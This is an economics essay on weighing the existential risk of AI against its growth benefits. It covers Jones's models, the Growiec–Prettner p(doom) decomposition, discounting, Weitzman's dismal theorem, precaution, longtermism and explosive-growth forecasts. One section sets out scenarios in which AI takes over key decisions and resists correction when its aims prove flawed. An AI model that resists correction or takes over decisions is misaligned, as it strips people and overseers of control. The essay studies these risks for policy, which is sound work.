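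This is a good argument against slowing down alone, at least for a country with a small lead. If a less careful rival catches up, the world faces the same danger slightly later, or a worse one. The argument doesn't apply to countries slowing down together, which is what Amodei eventually wants. "Whoever wins AI wins" also assumes that the winner can control what it has built, but if alignment fails, the country that builds it first loses along with everyone else.

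A joint slowdown needs trust, and there was little that month. Linford (2026) reports in *Beijing calls the AI slowdown a Cold War playbook* that Amodei's essay also urged Washington to hold China back, and that Beijing's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering". Chinese experts told Qi of the Global Times that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thought global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident.

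## What economic models say when they include extinction

Bostrom's calculation weighs years of life against other years of life. A government also has to weigh lives against income, so it needs to put a price on a small risk of death. Economists have had such a price for decades, and a few have now applied it to AI.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose a dangerous road junction will kill one person in a town of 100,000, nobody knows whom, and each resident would pay $100 to have it fixed. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death, so the value of a statistical life (VSL) in this town is $10 million. Economists estimate the VSL from people's actual choices, such as how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job. The VSL applies only to small risks. Nobody would agree to certain death for $10 million, and hardly anyone could pay $1 million to avoid a 10% risk of death.

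US agencies value a life at about $10 million or more when they assess safety rules. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, converts this into a value for each year of life. A 40-year-old American might live another 40 years, so each year is worth about $250,000. That is about six times the roughly $40,000 that the average American consumes in a year.

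### Jones's rule for when to stop

Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by g a year but has a chance δ of killing everyone in each year it runs. People run it for T years, switch it off, and live at the level they have reached from then on. If c₀ is consumption today, then

consumption after T years = c₀ × e^(gT)

chance of surviving T years = e^(−δT)

Let u(c) be the well-being that a person gets from a year of consuming c, and u′(c) the well-being from one extra dollar. Running the AI for another year carries a chance δ of losing u(c) in every later year. It also raises consumption by g × c, which adds g × c × u′(c) to well-being in every later year. The size of the population and the discount rate multiply both sides equally, so they cancel out. People should keep going as long as

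δ × u(c) ≤ g × c × u′(c)

which is the same as

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) ≤ g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones calls it v, and it is about 6 in the United States today. So people should stop when v reaches g/δ.

Jones sets g at 10%, about five times the usual American growth rate, and δ at 1%. Then g/δ is 10, so people should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six. How long that takes depends on risk aversion, γ.

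If γ is 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. With today's consumption set to 1, the value of a year of life is v = 6 + ln(c). It reaches 10 when ln(c) is 4, so people are e^4, or about 55, times as rich as today. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before, and v = 7c − 1. v reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or about 1.57. People stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and the total risk is about 4%.

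| Yearly risk (δ) | g/δ | Log utility (γ = 1) | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 40 years, 33% total risk | 4.5 years, 4% total risk |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 6.7 years, 10% total risk | 11 months, 1.4% total risk |
| 2% | 5 | Stop at once | Stop at once |

Jones gives the results for 1% and 2%, and the same formulas produce the row between them.

### Why the answer swings so much

Risk aversion, measured by γ, determines how quickly life becomes more valuable as people get richer. When income doubles, the value of a year of life rises from 6 years of consumption to 6.7 under log utility, where γ is 1, but to 13 if γ is 2. Well-being also has a ceiling when γ is above 1. In Jones's example with γ at 2, well-being is 6 today and could never exceed 7, even with infinite income. Americans would already have six sevenths of the maximum, so they would have little reason to risk extinction for the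 rest.

Under log utility, utility has no ceiling as income grows, so people would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite income. Jones finds this unappealing, and most economists who study the question also put γ above 1, the value it takes under log utility.

The yearly risk of extinction, δ, matters just as much. With 10% growth, people should stop running the AI at once if δ is above 10%/6, or about 1.7%. Hubinger's estimate of at least 10% within a decade comes to a little over 1% a year, which would let people run the AI for a while. Christiano's estimate for the coming year is closer to 10%, which would mean nobody should run it at all, whatever their risk aversion.

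Lower growth makes the rule stricter. The economists in Karger's survey expected growth of only 3.5% even from very capable AI. At that rate, people should stop at any yearly risk above about 0.6%. Even that limit is too high, because Jones's first model assumes that growth ends for good when the AI is switched off. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an online extension of the model by Tom Houlden, allows for growth without AI, which weakens the case for taking large risks. If the economy would grow by 2.5% without AI, AI adds only one percentage point, and the limit falls to at most about 0.17% a year.

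So economists who expect little growth from AI have the least reason to risk extinction for that growth. Most of them would reply that an AI too weak to transform the economy is also too weak to kill everyone. Jones partly agrees, since he thinks enormous growth and existential risk are likely to occur together or not at all.

### Longer lives as part of the prize

Jones's second model has a single risk, which people face when they first switch the AI on. He asks how high that risk can be before they should refuse. If γ is 2, total well-being over the whole future is

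W = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

where r is the discount rate plus the yearly death rate. Jones uses 1% for each, after allowing for births, so r is 2%. Without AI, the economy grows by 2% a year and W is 350 − 25 = 325. If W is higher with AI, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/W.

| What AI brings if people survive | W | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 342 | 4.9% |
| Infinite income at once | 350 | 7.1% |
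| 10% growth and half the death rate | 458 | 29% |
| Infinite income and half the death rate | 467 | 30% |

Infinite income adds only 25 to a total of 325, because of the ceiling on well-being. Halving the death rate adds far more, because it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and the second hundred years are as good as the first. A cure for cancer also directly offsets the danger of extinction, which matters in this model only as one more way for each person to die. With γ at 3, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk even more sharply, from 1.9% to 26.5%.

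Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would think extinction worse and want lower limits on the risk. He also leaves out the option of waiting until researchers have made AI safer. If people could have the same medicine ten years later at a tenth of the risk, very few would want to accept a 29% risk of extinction now.

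### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much is worth spending to make it less dangerous. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, the $100,000 comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year.

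Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those it infected. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit the deaths. This shows that a rich country will make large sacrifices to avoid a risk smaller than many experts' estimates for AI, though Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

The $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, so the right budget depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, there is a 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Half of that risk would remain however much anyone spent, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. In his model, the best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

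Changing one assumption at a time gives a best budget of between 5.9% of GDP, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5%, if people also care about one future generation as large as the present one. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was tiny or the spending achieved too little. He told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

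Spending 15.8% of GDP is hard to reconcile with the value of a statistical life that Jones starts from. Over ten years, it would cost each American about $134,000 and lower their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The discrepancy seems to arise because the model treats the ten years as one period but measures the value of life in single years of consumption, so it counts ten years of sacrifice as one. With all ten years counted, the same assumptions justify no spending unless the risk is above about 2.4%, and they justify 15.8% of GDP if the risk is 10%. The simulations use the same formula, so their average is probably much too high as well.

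Spending 1% of GDP, about $310 billion, could still be worthwhile. There are about 340 million Americans, so the money would be worth spending if it lowered their risk of death by about 1 in 11,000. If the risk from AI is 1%, that means removing just under a hundredth of that risk. Jones's main example assumes that the money would remove only about a third as much, but neither he nor anyone else has data on what safety spending achieves. The first few billion dollars surely do more good per dollar than the last few billion of a programme that costs a year's GDP. The case for spending a lot more than zero is therefore much stronger than the case for any particular share of GDP.

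The case for spending more on prevention doesn't require much concern for future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Jones's main example gives no weight to people who are not yet born.

### Growiec and Prettner's very low limit

Jakub Growiec of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics and Klaus Prettner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business would accept far less risk than Jones. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), first circulated in 2025, they divide the future according to four questions. Does transformative AI arrive (probability p₁)? If so, does it take over the most important decisions (p₂)? If it does, are its aims misaligned from the start (p₃)? And if its aims are good at first, does it resist correction when they later turn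 out to be flawed (p₄)? Then

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, p(doom) is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%.

They describe five ways for a takeover to end badly:

- The AI doesn't care about people at all.
- It cares about human welfare but leaves out something vital, such as fresh water.
- It counts something deadly as good for people, such as a new addictive drug.
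- It makes the economy grow but ignores side effects that slowly become lethal.
- It stops working after people have forgotten how to run the world without it.

Even the good outcome in Growiec and Prettner's model, "cornucopia", involves a takeover. They think growth of 20% to 30% a year is possible only if AI makes the decisions, because people are too slow, so in their model nobody can have that growth and stay in charge. If people could supervise AI without losing most of the benefits, there would be less reason to gamble on a takeover.

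They then ask how large a risk of immediate extinction a planner acting for everyone would accept in return for growth of 30% instead of 1.75%. Under their preferred assumptions, a γ of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept a risk of 0.28%. If extinction were certain but came later, the planner would accept it only if it were at least 196 years away. The two answers are equivalent because, at a 3% discount rate, everything that happens after 196 years has only about 0.28% of the total weight.

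These limits are so low mainly because Growiec and Prettner value life by setting well-being to zero at bare subsistence, rather than by using the VSL. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence amount. For an average American, subsistence would then be less than a dollar a year. If γ is 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million, compared with six years of consumption, or $250,000, for Jones. The last column of the table repeats Growiec and Prettner's calculation with Jones's figure.

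| γ | Limit in Growiec and Prettner | Limit if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Pethokoukis (2025), in *The economics of AI apocalypse*, complained that the conclusions of an early version depend entirely on assumptions that nobody can prove. The table supports this complaint. A government that values lives in the usual way should not treat 0.28% as the limit. But even 16% is lower than Amodei's 2025 estimate of 25%, though his estimate covered more than extinction.

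Pethokoukis also thought that Growiec and Prettner were too dismissive of other dangers that AI might reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war. In their 2026 version, they answer that the risk from a misaligned AI seems several orders of magnitude larger than the risks AI could remove. That may be right, but it relies on the same kind of guess about p(doom) as the rest of their argument.

Their estimates of what people would pay are less sensitive to the value of life. Even under log utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Growth of 30% makes this more plausible, because the remaining eighth would match today's consumption within about seven years.

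### Adopting slowly in order to learn

All these models treat the risk as known. Acemoglu, who expects modest gains from AI, has also studied what to do about a powerful technology while people are still learning how dangerous it is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch to a better technology one industry at a time. If the technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the industries that have already adopted it will be unable to switch back.

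In their example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. The damage in each affected industry is one to five times what the industry produces, and half of the industries that use the technology cannot stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming has fallen from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. It is therefore best to introduce the technology in the least dangerous industries first and add the others as confidence in its safety grows.

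If the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it raises growth to 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60. A technology that raises growth more should spread more slowly because the damage it could do grows with its power. Faster growth also moves more of the benefits into the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. If the possible damage is small compared with what the technology produces, a technology that raises growth more should instead spread faster.

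Without regulation, companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI that floods a country with disinformation, so it would be among the first to use it when it should be among the last. A single tax on AI would delay every company but leave the order unchanged. Acemoglu and Lensman show that banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen can be better than no regulation.

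This argument for caution comes from an economist who prefers to discuss jobs, and it fits extinction poorly. Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage as lost output, and their examples are disinformation, mass unemployment and cyberattacks. They also assume that people learn about the danger equally fast whether they use the technology widely or hardly at all. That is plausible for disinformation, but with superintelligence, many years without harm may show only that nobody has built it yet.

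### Who supplies the probability and who takes the risk

None of these economists estimated the chance of extinction. Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up". Growiec and Prettner, who call their four probabilities rough guesses, chose them to match what well-known people have said about p(doom). Acemoglu and Lensman took 10% from a survey of AI researchers and doubled it to cover lesser disasters. So the models cannot help settle whether Hubinger or the superforecasters are right.

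These models are more useful for identifying which disagreements matter. The median AI researcher's 5% estimate of extinction risk is almost exactly Jones's limit of 4.9% for fast growth with γ at 2. Someone who believes that estimate should therefore be nearly undecided about building the AI, and small changes in the estimate would change the decision. If AI also halves the death rate, 5% is far below the limit. Anyone who hopes for that much from AI medicine and still wants to stop probably thinks the risk is much higher than 5%, expects to get the same cures more safely by waiting, or considers extinction much worse than the same number of separate deaths.

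A higher probability of extinction does not always strengthen the case for action. In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the risk of extinction works like a discount rate, so people who expect extinction value the future less and have less reason to protect it.

Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, calculates what a planner should do on everyone's behalf, but AI has no such planner. Jones told Gilson (2024), in *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. For example, suppose the yearly risk is 1%. A public with a γ of 2 would want to stop after 4.5 years, when the total risk is 4%. If the people who run AI companies have log utility, they would want to continue for 40 years, exposing everyone to a total risk of 33%. Growiec and Prettner share this worry and add that rivalry may force even cautious leaders to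 gamble.

The best choice also depends on income. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, the average American should refuse to run the AI at all. By the same formula, someone with half as much money would want to run it for about five years, because they have less to lose and more to gain from growth. Rich countries that slow AI down may therefore be making a choice that many people in poor countries would reject, but if they develop it quickly, they impose a risk on those people without asking them.

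Rivalry widens the gap. In the two-player race of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a planner deciding whether to deploy an AI counts both sides' losses, while each side counts only its own. The developers with the strongest incentive to race are those who fear extinction most and trust their rivals' safety work least, so a company's sincere fear of extinction may make it go faster.

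## How to weigh a small or unknown chance of disaster

Many people reject the way these economic models weigh extinction against the gains from AI. Some think a guessed probability is too weak a reason to give up real growth, while others would not accept any risk of extinction, however small.

### What a distant harm is worth today

Governments often use cost-benefit analysis to judge safety measures. An analyst multiplies each harm that a measure could prevent by its probability, adds up the results, and checks whether the total exceeds the cost. Future harms count for less, at a yearly discount rate r:

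value today = harm / (1 + r)^years

Suppose a disaster will do $1 trillion of damage 100 years from now. At a discount rate of 1%, preventing it is worth $1 trillion / 2.70, or about $370 billion today. At 5%, it is worth $1 trillion / 131.5, or about $7.6 billion, which is almost 50 times less.

Economists commonly build the rate from two parts:

r = ρ + γ × g

The first part of the discount rate, ρ, marks down future well-being merely because it is in the future. The second part multiplies risk aversion, γ, by the growth of consumption, g, because people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. If ρ is 1%, γ is 2 and growth is 2%, the rate is 5%. If ρ is zero, γ is 1 and growth is 1%, the rate is 1%.

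Economists can forecast growth, but choosing ρ is largely an ethical decision. With ρ at 1%, a death in 100 years counts for 37% of a death today. The British economist Nicholas Stern has argued that ρ should be about zero, because being born later does not make a person matter less. Studies in macroeconomics and finance suggest 2% to 5%, but Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, call ρ and γ choices for policymakers and say that no single value is correct. Market data can show how impatient people are about their own money, but that doesn't determine how much future generations should count.

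The timing of the harm matters less for AI than for slower dangers, because many of the people who fear a catastrophe expect it soon. A $1 trillion loss in ten years is equivalent to losing $905 billion today at a discount rate of 1%, or $614 billion at 5%. But extinction would also take away every later year. If each of those years is as good as this one, together they are worth 100 times this year at 1% and only 20 times at 5%. Discounting the loss because future people will be richer also makes no sense if the catastrophe kills them.

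### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, thought that arguments about discounting might matter less than how bad things could get. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved that the expected loss has no upper bound when extreme outcomes stay likely enough, a result he called the "dismal theorem".

Planners can usually ignore the most extreme cases. The Yale economist William Nordhaus gives the example of a town that prepares for the worst earthquake in 100 years and so bans building within 100 metres of a fault. If the town also considers the worst earthquake in 1,000 years, and then in 10,000, the best distance normally changes little. Under the dismal theorem, it would keep growing without limit, perhaps to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000.

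Suppose, for example, that each level of disaster is half as likely as the level below it. If each level is also 1.5 times as bad as the one below, it adds 0.75 times as much to the expected loss, and the total never exceeds four times the first amount. If each level is twice as bad, every level adds the same amount and the total grows without limit.

In Weitzman's model, the probabilities fall too slowly because people have to learn from limited data how widely outcomes vary. Disasters are rare, so the data contain few of them. Let s be the size of a disaster, measured so that each extra unit divides consumption by about 2.7. For large s,

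probability falls roughly like 1 / s^m

value of an extra dollar to the survivors rises like e^(γs)

More evidence raises m, but an exponential eventually outgrows any power of s, so no finite amount of evidence removes the problem.

Weitzman avoided an infinite answer by assuming a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He derived this minimum from a figure like the value of a statistical life. If that figure is 1,000 times a person's consumption and γ is 2, people would give up 83% of consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If it is 100 times, his rough estimate for an ordinary statistical life, they would give up 33%. The answer therefore depends heavily on that figure, which nobody knows for a whole civilisation.

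### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus objected in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem requires very strong assumptions. One is that the harm becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them costs too much.

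He also used the output of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 to check how quickly real disasters become rarer as they get worse. Output fell by more than half within a decade in about 1% of cases. Larger falls became rare quickly enough that, by his estimate, the theorem would apply only if γ were at least 4, which he considered higher than economists normally find. But Martin and Pindyck report values from 2 to 5 in research on finance and macroeconomics, so the theorem could still apply.

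His third objection was that Weitzman's model contains no policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, for example, their probability would not affect what anyone should do.

Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a "loaded gun", but he included "robotic enslavement" among the unlikely events worth attention. Weitzman had put "runaway computer systems" on a similar list, though he thought climate change was much more worrying because people knew less about the limits of the damage it could do. Past asteroid collisions, for example, give some idea of the odds of another. By the same reasoning, his theorem might also apply to AI that is smarter than people.

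National output is poor evidence about AI, because every country in the data survived. But the objection about infinite harm applies well to AI. If only people alive today count, extinction is a huge but finite loss, as in Jones's models, so the theorem does not justify unlimited spending to avoid it.

Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. One of those ideas is that an unknown probability is different from zero. If one expert puts the risk at 10% and another at 0.4%, someone who gives them equal weight should use the average, about 5%. The expected loss is then about half of the pessimist's figure, which may still be enormous.

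### Several catastrophes at once

A government also has to think about pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers, and judging each one separately can lead it to spend too much on prevention. In an example from Martin and Pindyck, two catastrophes are each certain to halve consumption later unless people prevent them. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption now and 35% later. In the table, γ is 2, there is no discounting, and a well-being score closer to zero is better.

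| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 100 | 25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 65 | 32.5 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 42.25 | 42.25 | −4.73 |

People would give up as much as 40% of consumption to prevent either catastrophe on its own, so each measure, considered alone, is worth its 35% cost. But preventing both is worse than preventing only one, because paying for the first measure leaves people poorer and less able to spare the money for the second.

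A second possible catastrophe can also strengthen the case for preventing the first, because it would make the future poorer and what is left more important to protect. If the first were the only threat, people would give up just 33% to prevent it, so a measure that cost 35% would not be worthwhile.

Many small measures can together create the same problem. Suppose there are many dangers, and preventing each one is worth 2% of consumption but costs 1.5%. The best policy is then to prevent 17 of them if γ is 2, but only six if γ is 4, and to accept the rest.

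Martin and Pindyck then applied the method to seven real dangers, not including AI, using rough figures. With γ at 2, the best policy did not include preventing a climate catastrophe or earthquakes, although preventing either would have been worthwhile if considered alone. With γ at 4, it included preventing the climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. In some cases it is better to prevent two lesser catastrophes and accept the worst one, so dealing with the worst danger first and then considering the others can lead to the wrong choice.

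How much this matters for AI depends on the size of the programme. Spending 0.1% of GDP on AI safety would hardly affect what a country can afford to spend on pandemics, but spending 15.8%, as in Jones's main example, would change the case for every other large programme.

### Precaution and the worst case

The precautionary principle is meant to work without good probabilities. In its mild form, it means that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for putting off affordable protection, and few economists would object to that. In its strong form, it forbids an activity until someone shows that the activity is safe. A related rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

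Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, objects that the strong principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. It would forbid stopping AI, for example, because nobody can show that stopping is safe. Stopping might delay a cure for cancer or leave people with a weaker defence against an engineered virus. He thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people focus on one danger and overlook the others. Weitzman had a similar worry about his own theorem and asked whether it would "freeze all progress if taken too literally".

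Maximin runs into the same difficulty. Extinction is the worst outcome of building superintelligence, but also of not building it, because a pandemic or a rival's AI might kill everyone. To choose between the two, people again need probabilities, to judge which is more likely to end in extinction. Sunstein accepts a narrower rule, under which governments guard against the worst case when nobody can estimate the odds and the protection is not itself ruinous. That rule could justify strict testing of new models, but it is less helpful for deciding on a halt of several decades, because people disagree about whether the halt would be ruinous.

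Another way to avoid exact figures is to act on any risk above some low threshold. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that there is at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years and that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it. He thinks this is enough to justify urgent research and precautions, though he leaves open which ones.

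One commenter replied that the chance in any decade is far below 1%, and that safety research achieves little before the technology exists. Another thought even a 0.5% chance within a decade was worth worrying about. With a threshold, the exact figure doesn't matter for most people, but those who put the risk close to the threshold still have to argue about it.

### How much future generations count

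Longtermists, who give great weight to how the distant future goes, say that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out most of what extinction would destroy. Suppose 10 billion people are alive at any time over the next 10,000 years, and each lives 100 years. That makes a trillion future people, about 120 times as many as are alive now. If their lives would be good, and if it is a loss when good lives never begin, then preventing extinction is worth far more than saving everyone alive today.

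Many people reject the second condition. They think it matters how well future people live, but not whether those people exist. The argument also works only if ρ is almost zero. If ρ is 1%, the well-being of people 1,000 years from now counts about 1/20,000 as much as that of people today, so those trillion lives add almost nothing to the calculation.

Critics add that a large enough future can make almost any sacrifice look worthwhile. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with the thought experiment Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger asks for a man's wallet and promises to come back with a fortune. If the wallet holds $10 and the man sees a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting $1 million, the expected payoff is $100, so he should hand it over. If he is more sceptical, the mugger can promise more. Two standard responses are to cap how much any outcome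 can be worth and to ignore extremely small probabilities.

Naudé, an economist, accused longtermists of "Pascalian fanaticism". He regarded existential risk from AI as science fiction in 2022, yet he wanted economists to study it more. His accusation is fair against anyone who would give up a large part of the world's income to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. It does not apply to the typical AI researcher's estimate of 5%, because people buy insurance against much less likely events.

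### The case that does not need future generations

Shulman and Thornley agree that the longtermist argument "overshoots". Taken seriously, it could lead a government to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. Voters would not accept this, so Shulman and Thornley propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead.

They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then goes as follows:

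- Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
- Among 330 million Americans, that prevents about 181,500 deaths on average.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US transport department uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, this comes to $646 billion.

The package passes even with a low value of life and a high discount rate. About 80% of the years of life it saves belong to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone is worth $517 billion.

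The least supported number is the 0.1 percentage points by which the package is assumed to lower the risk. Shulman and Thornley consider this conservative and think 0.5 is more realistic, but they have no measurements of what the package would achieve. Under their other assumptions, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 points. They estimate the total risk at 1.85% per decade, so the package would have to remove about a thirtieth of it. If the true risk were a tenth as high, the package would have to remove about a third, which is much less plausible.

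The total also mainly supports spending on pandemics, because AI safety gets at most $10 billion of it. By the same method, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction by AI at 0.38% by 2100, or about 0.05% per decade. The research would need to remove only about 3% of even that risk, so people who think AI is very unlikely to kill everyone can still support much more AI safety research.

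### When the exact probability matters

Chappell says that when other philosophers dismiss AI risk, he usually cannot tell whether they think the probability is negligible or think people should ignore it even if it is not. The dispute over p(doom) involves the same confusion. The table shows which decisions would change if the chance of extinction were 0.5% instead of 5%. The first two rows count only the 340 million Americans alive today, at $10 million a life and without discounting. The $3.1 trillion is 1% of American GDP for ten years.

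| Rule and decision | Risk of 5% | Risk of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit: spend $10 billion to remove a hundredth of the risk | Yes, worth $1.7 trillion | Yes, worth $170 billion |
| Cost-benefit: spend $3.1 trillion to remove a tenth of the risk | Yes, worth $17 trillion | No, worth $1.7 trillion |
| Take precautions against any risk above 1% | Yes | No |
| Maximin: avoid the option with the worst possible outcome | Same answer | Same answer |
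| Longtermism: spend $3.1 trillion to save a tenth of a trillion-person future from the risk | Yes, $620 per future life | Yes, $6,200 per future life |

The probability matters most to someone who uses cost-benefit analysis and is considering an expensive measure. Most economists are in that position when they hear a proposal to slow AI for years, so it is reasonable for them to ask where the 5% comes from. A longtermist or a follower of maximin would give the same answer at 0.5%, and may see the question as evasive. Bengio's call for research doesn't depend on the number either, because research costs little compared with what it might prevent. A critic who persuades people that the risk is 0.5% therefore seriously weakens the case for a long pause, but barely weakens the case for spending $10 billion on safety.

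## Whether more capable AI means very fast growth

The cost of a long pause depends on how much growth it would postpone. Published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The table shows how large an economy would be after ten years of growth at some of the best-known forecast rates. Where a forecast covers only AI's contribution, the table adds 2% for ordinary growth.

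| Forecast or scenario | Yearly growth | Economy after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2.1% | 1.2 |
| Goldman Sachs | 3.5% | 1.4 |
| Economists in Karger's survey, if AI advances rapidly | 3.5% | 1.4 |
| Korinek's fastest scenario | 18% | 5.2 |
| Explosive growth | 30% | 13.8 |

AI Frontiers puts Korinek's growth figure at 25 times Acemoglu's, but that compares Korinek's figure for one year with Acemoglu's total for ten. Per year, Korinek's figure is more than 200 times Acemoglu's.

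Tamay Besiroglu, who runs the AI company Mechanize, described the same divide at a Stanford seminar in October 2025, according to almamater.at's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*. Growth economists such as Angus Deaton and Robert Gordon expected economic growth of about 2% a year for the next century. Christiano gave a 40% chance that a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to capture its energy, would exist by 2040.

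### More output, more workers, more ideas

People who expect explosive growth look at a much longer record than most economists do. Income per person in the richest countries has grown steadily at about 2% a year for 150 years. But Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% soon after 1900.

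One argument that AI could bring very fast growth starts from a historical loop in which better ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. AI that can do people's work would restore it, because a company can buy more AI workers with its profits. But the ancient figures are rough, and one curve that fits them well predicts infinite output in 2047, so the history alone is weak evidence that AI will bring very fast growth.

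Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the same idea into the models that economists use for modern economies. In the simplest version,

output = A × K^β

where A is the level of technology and K is everything that investment can add to. Today K contains machines and buildings but not workers, because no company can manufacture people. Doubling K gives each worker twice as many machines, and output rises by much less than double. AI that can do people's work would become part of K. Doubling K would then double the workforce too, and output would roughly double, so β would be about 1.

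Some of the extra output pays for research, which raises A. Ideas get harder to find, and Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research eventually raises A by only about 25%. Doubling all inputs, including research, would then multiply output by 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. When doubling inputs more than doubles output, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. This condition holds for any β above about 0.68, since 2^0.68 × 1.25 is about 2.

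Growth could be explosive even without new ideas if AI workers were cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the hardware to match one human brain cost about $15,000 in 2023. At that price, output would grow by more than 30% a year if people invested a fifth of it, as rich countries often have. But nobody knows how much computing the brain does. If it does ten times as much as they assumed, each AI worker would cost $150,000, and people would have to invest everything they produce for output to grow that fast. Chips were halving in price about every two and a half years, so a decade of progress would more than offset the higher cost. The calculation also leaves out robots and assumes software as efficient as the brain.

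Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and people's preference for human therapists, and judged each unlikely to prevent explosive growth by itself. To prevent it, regulators would have to forgo enormous economic gains for decades. England once banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out, and the country gave up the ban in the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu thought explosive growth by 2100 was about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work. Davidson had earlier estimated a 30% chance under a similar condition.

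### Weak links

AI that can do most work may raise growth far less than AI that can do nearly all of it. Charles Jones, who built the models of extinction risk, points out that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Growth stayed at about 2% over that period, although, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) observes, someone who had known in 1970 how much computers would improve might well have predicted an unrecognisable economy.

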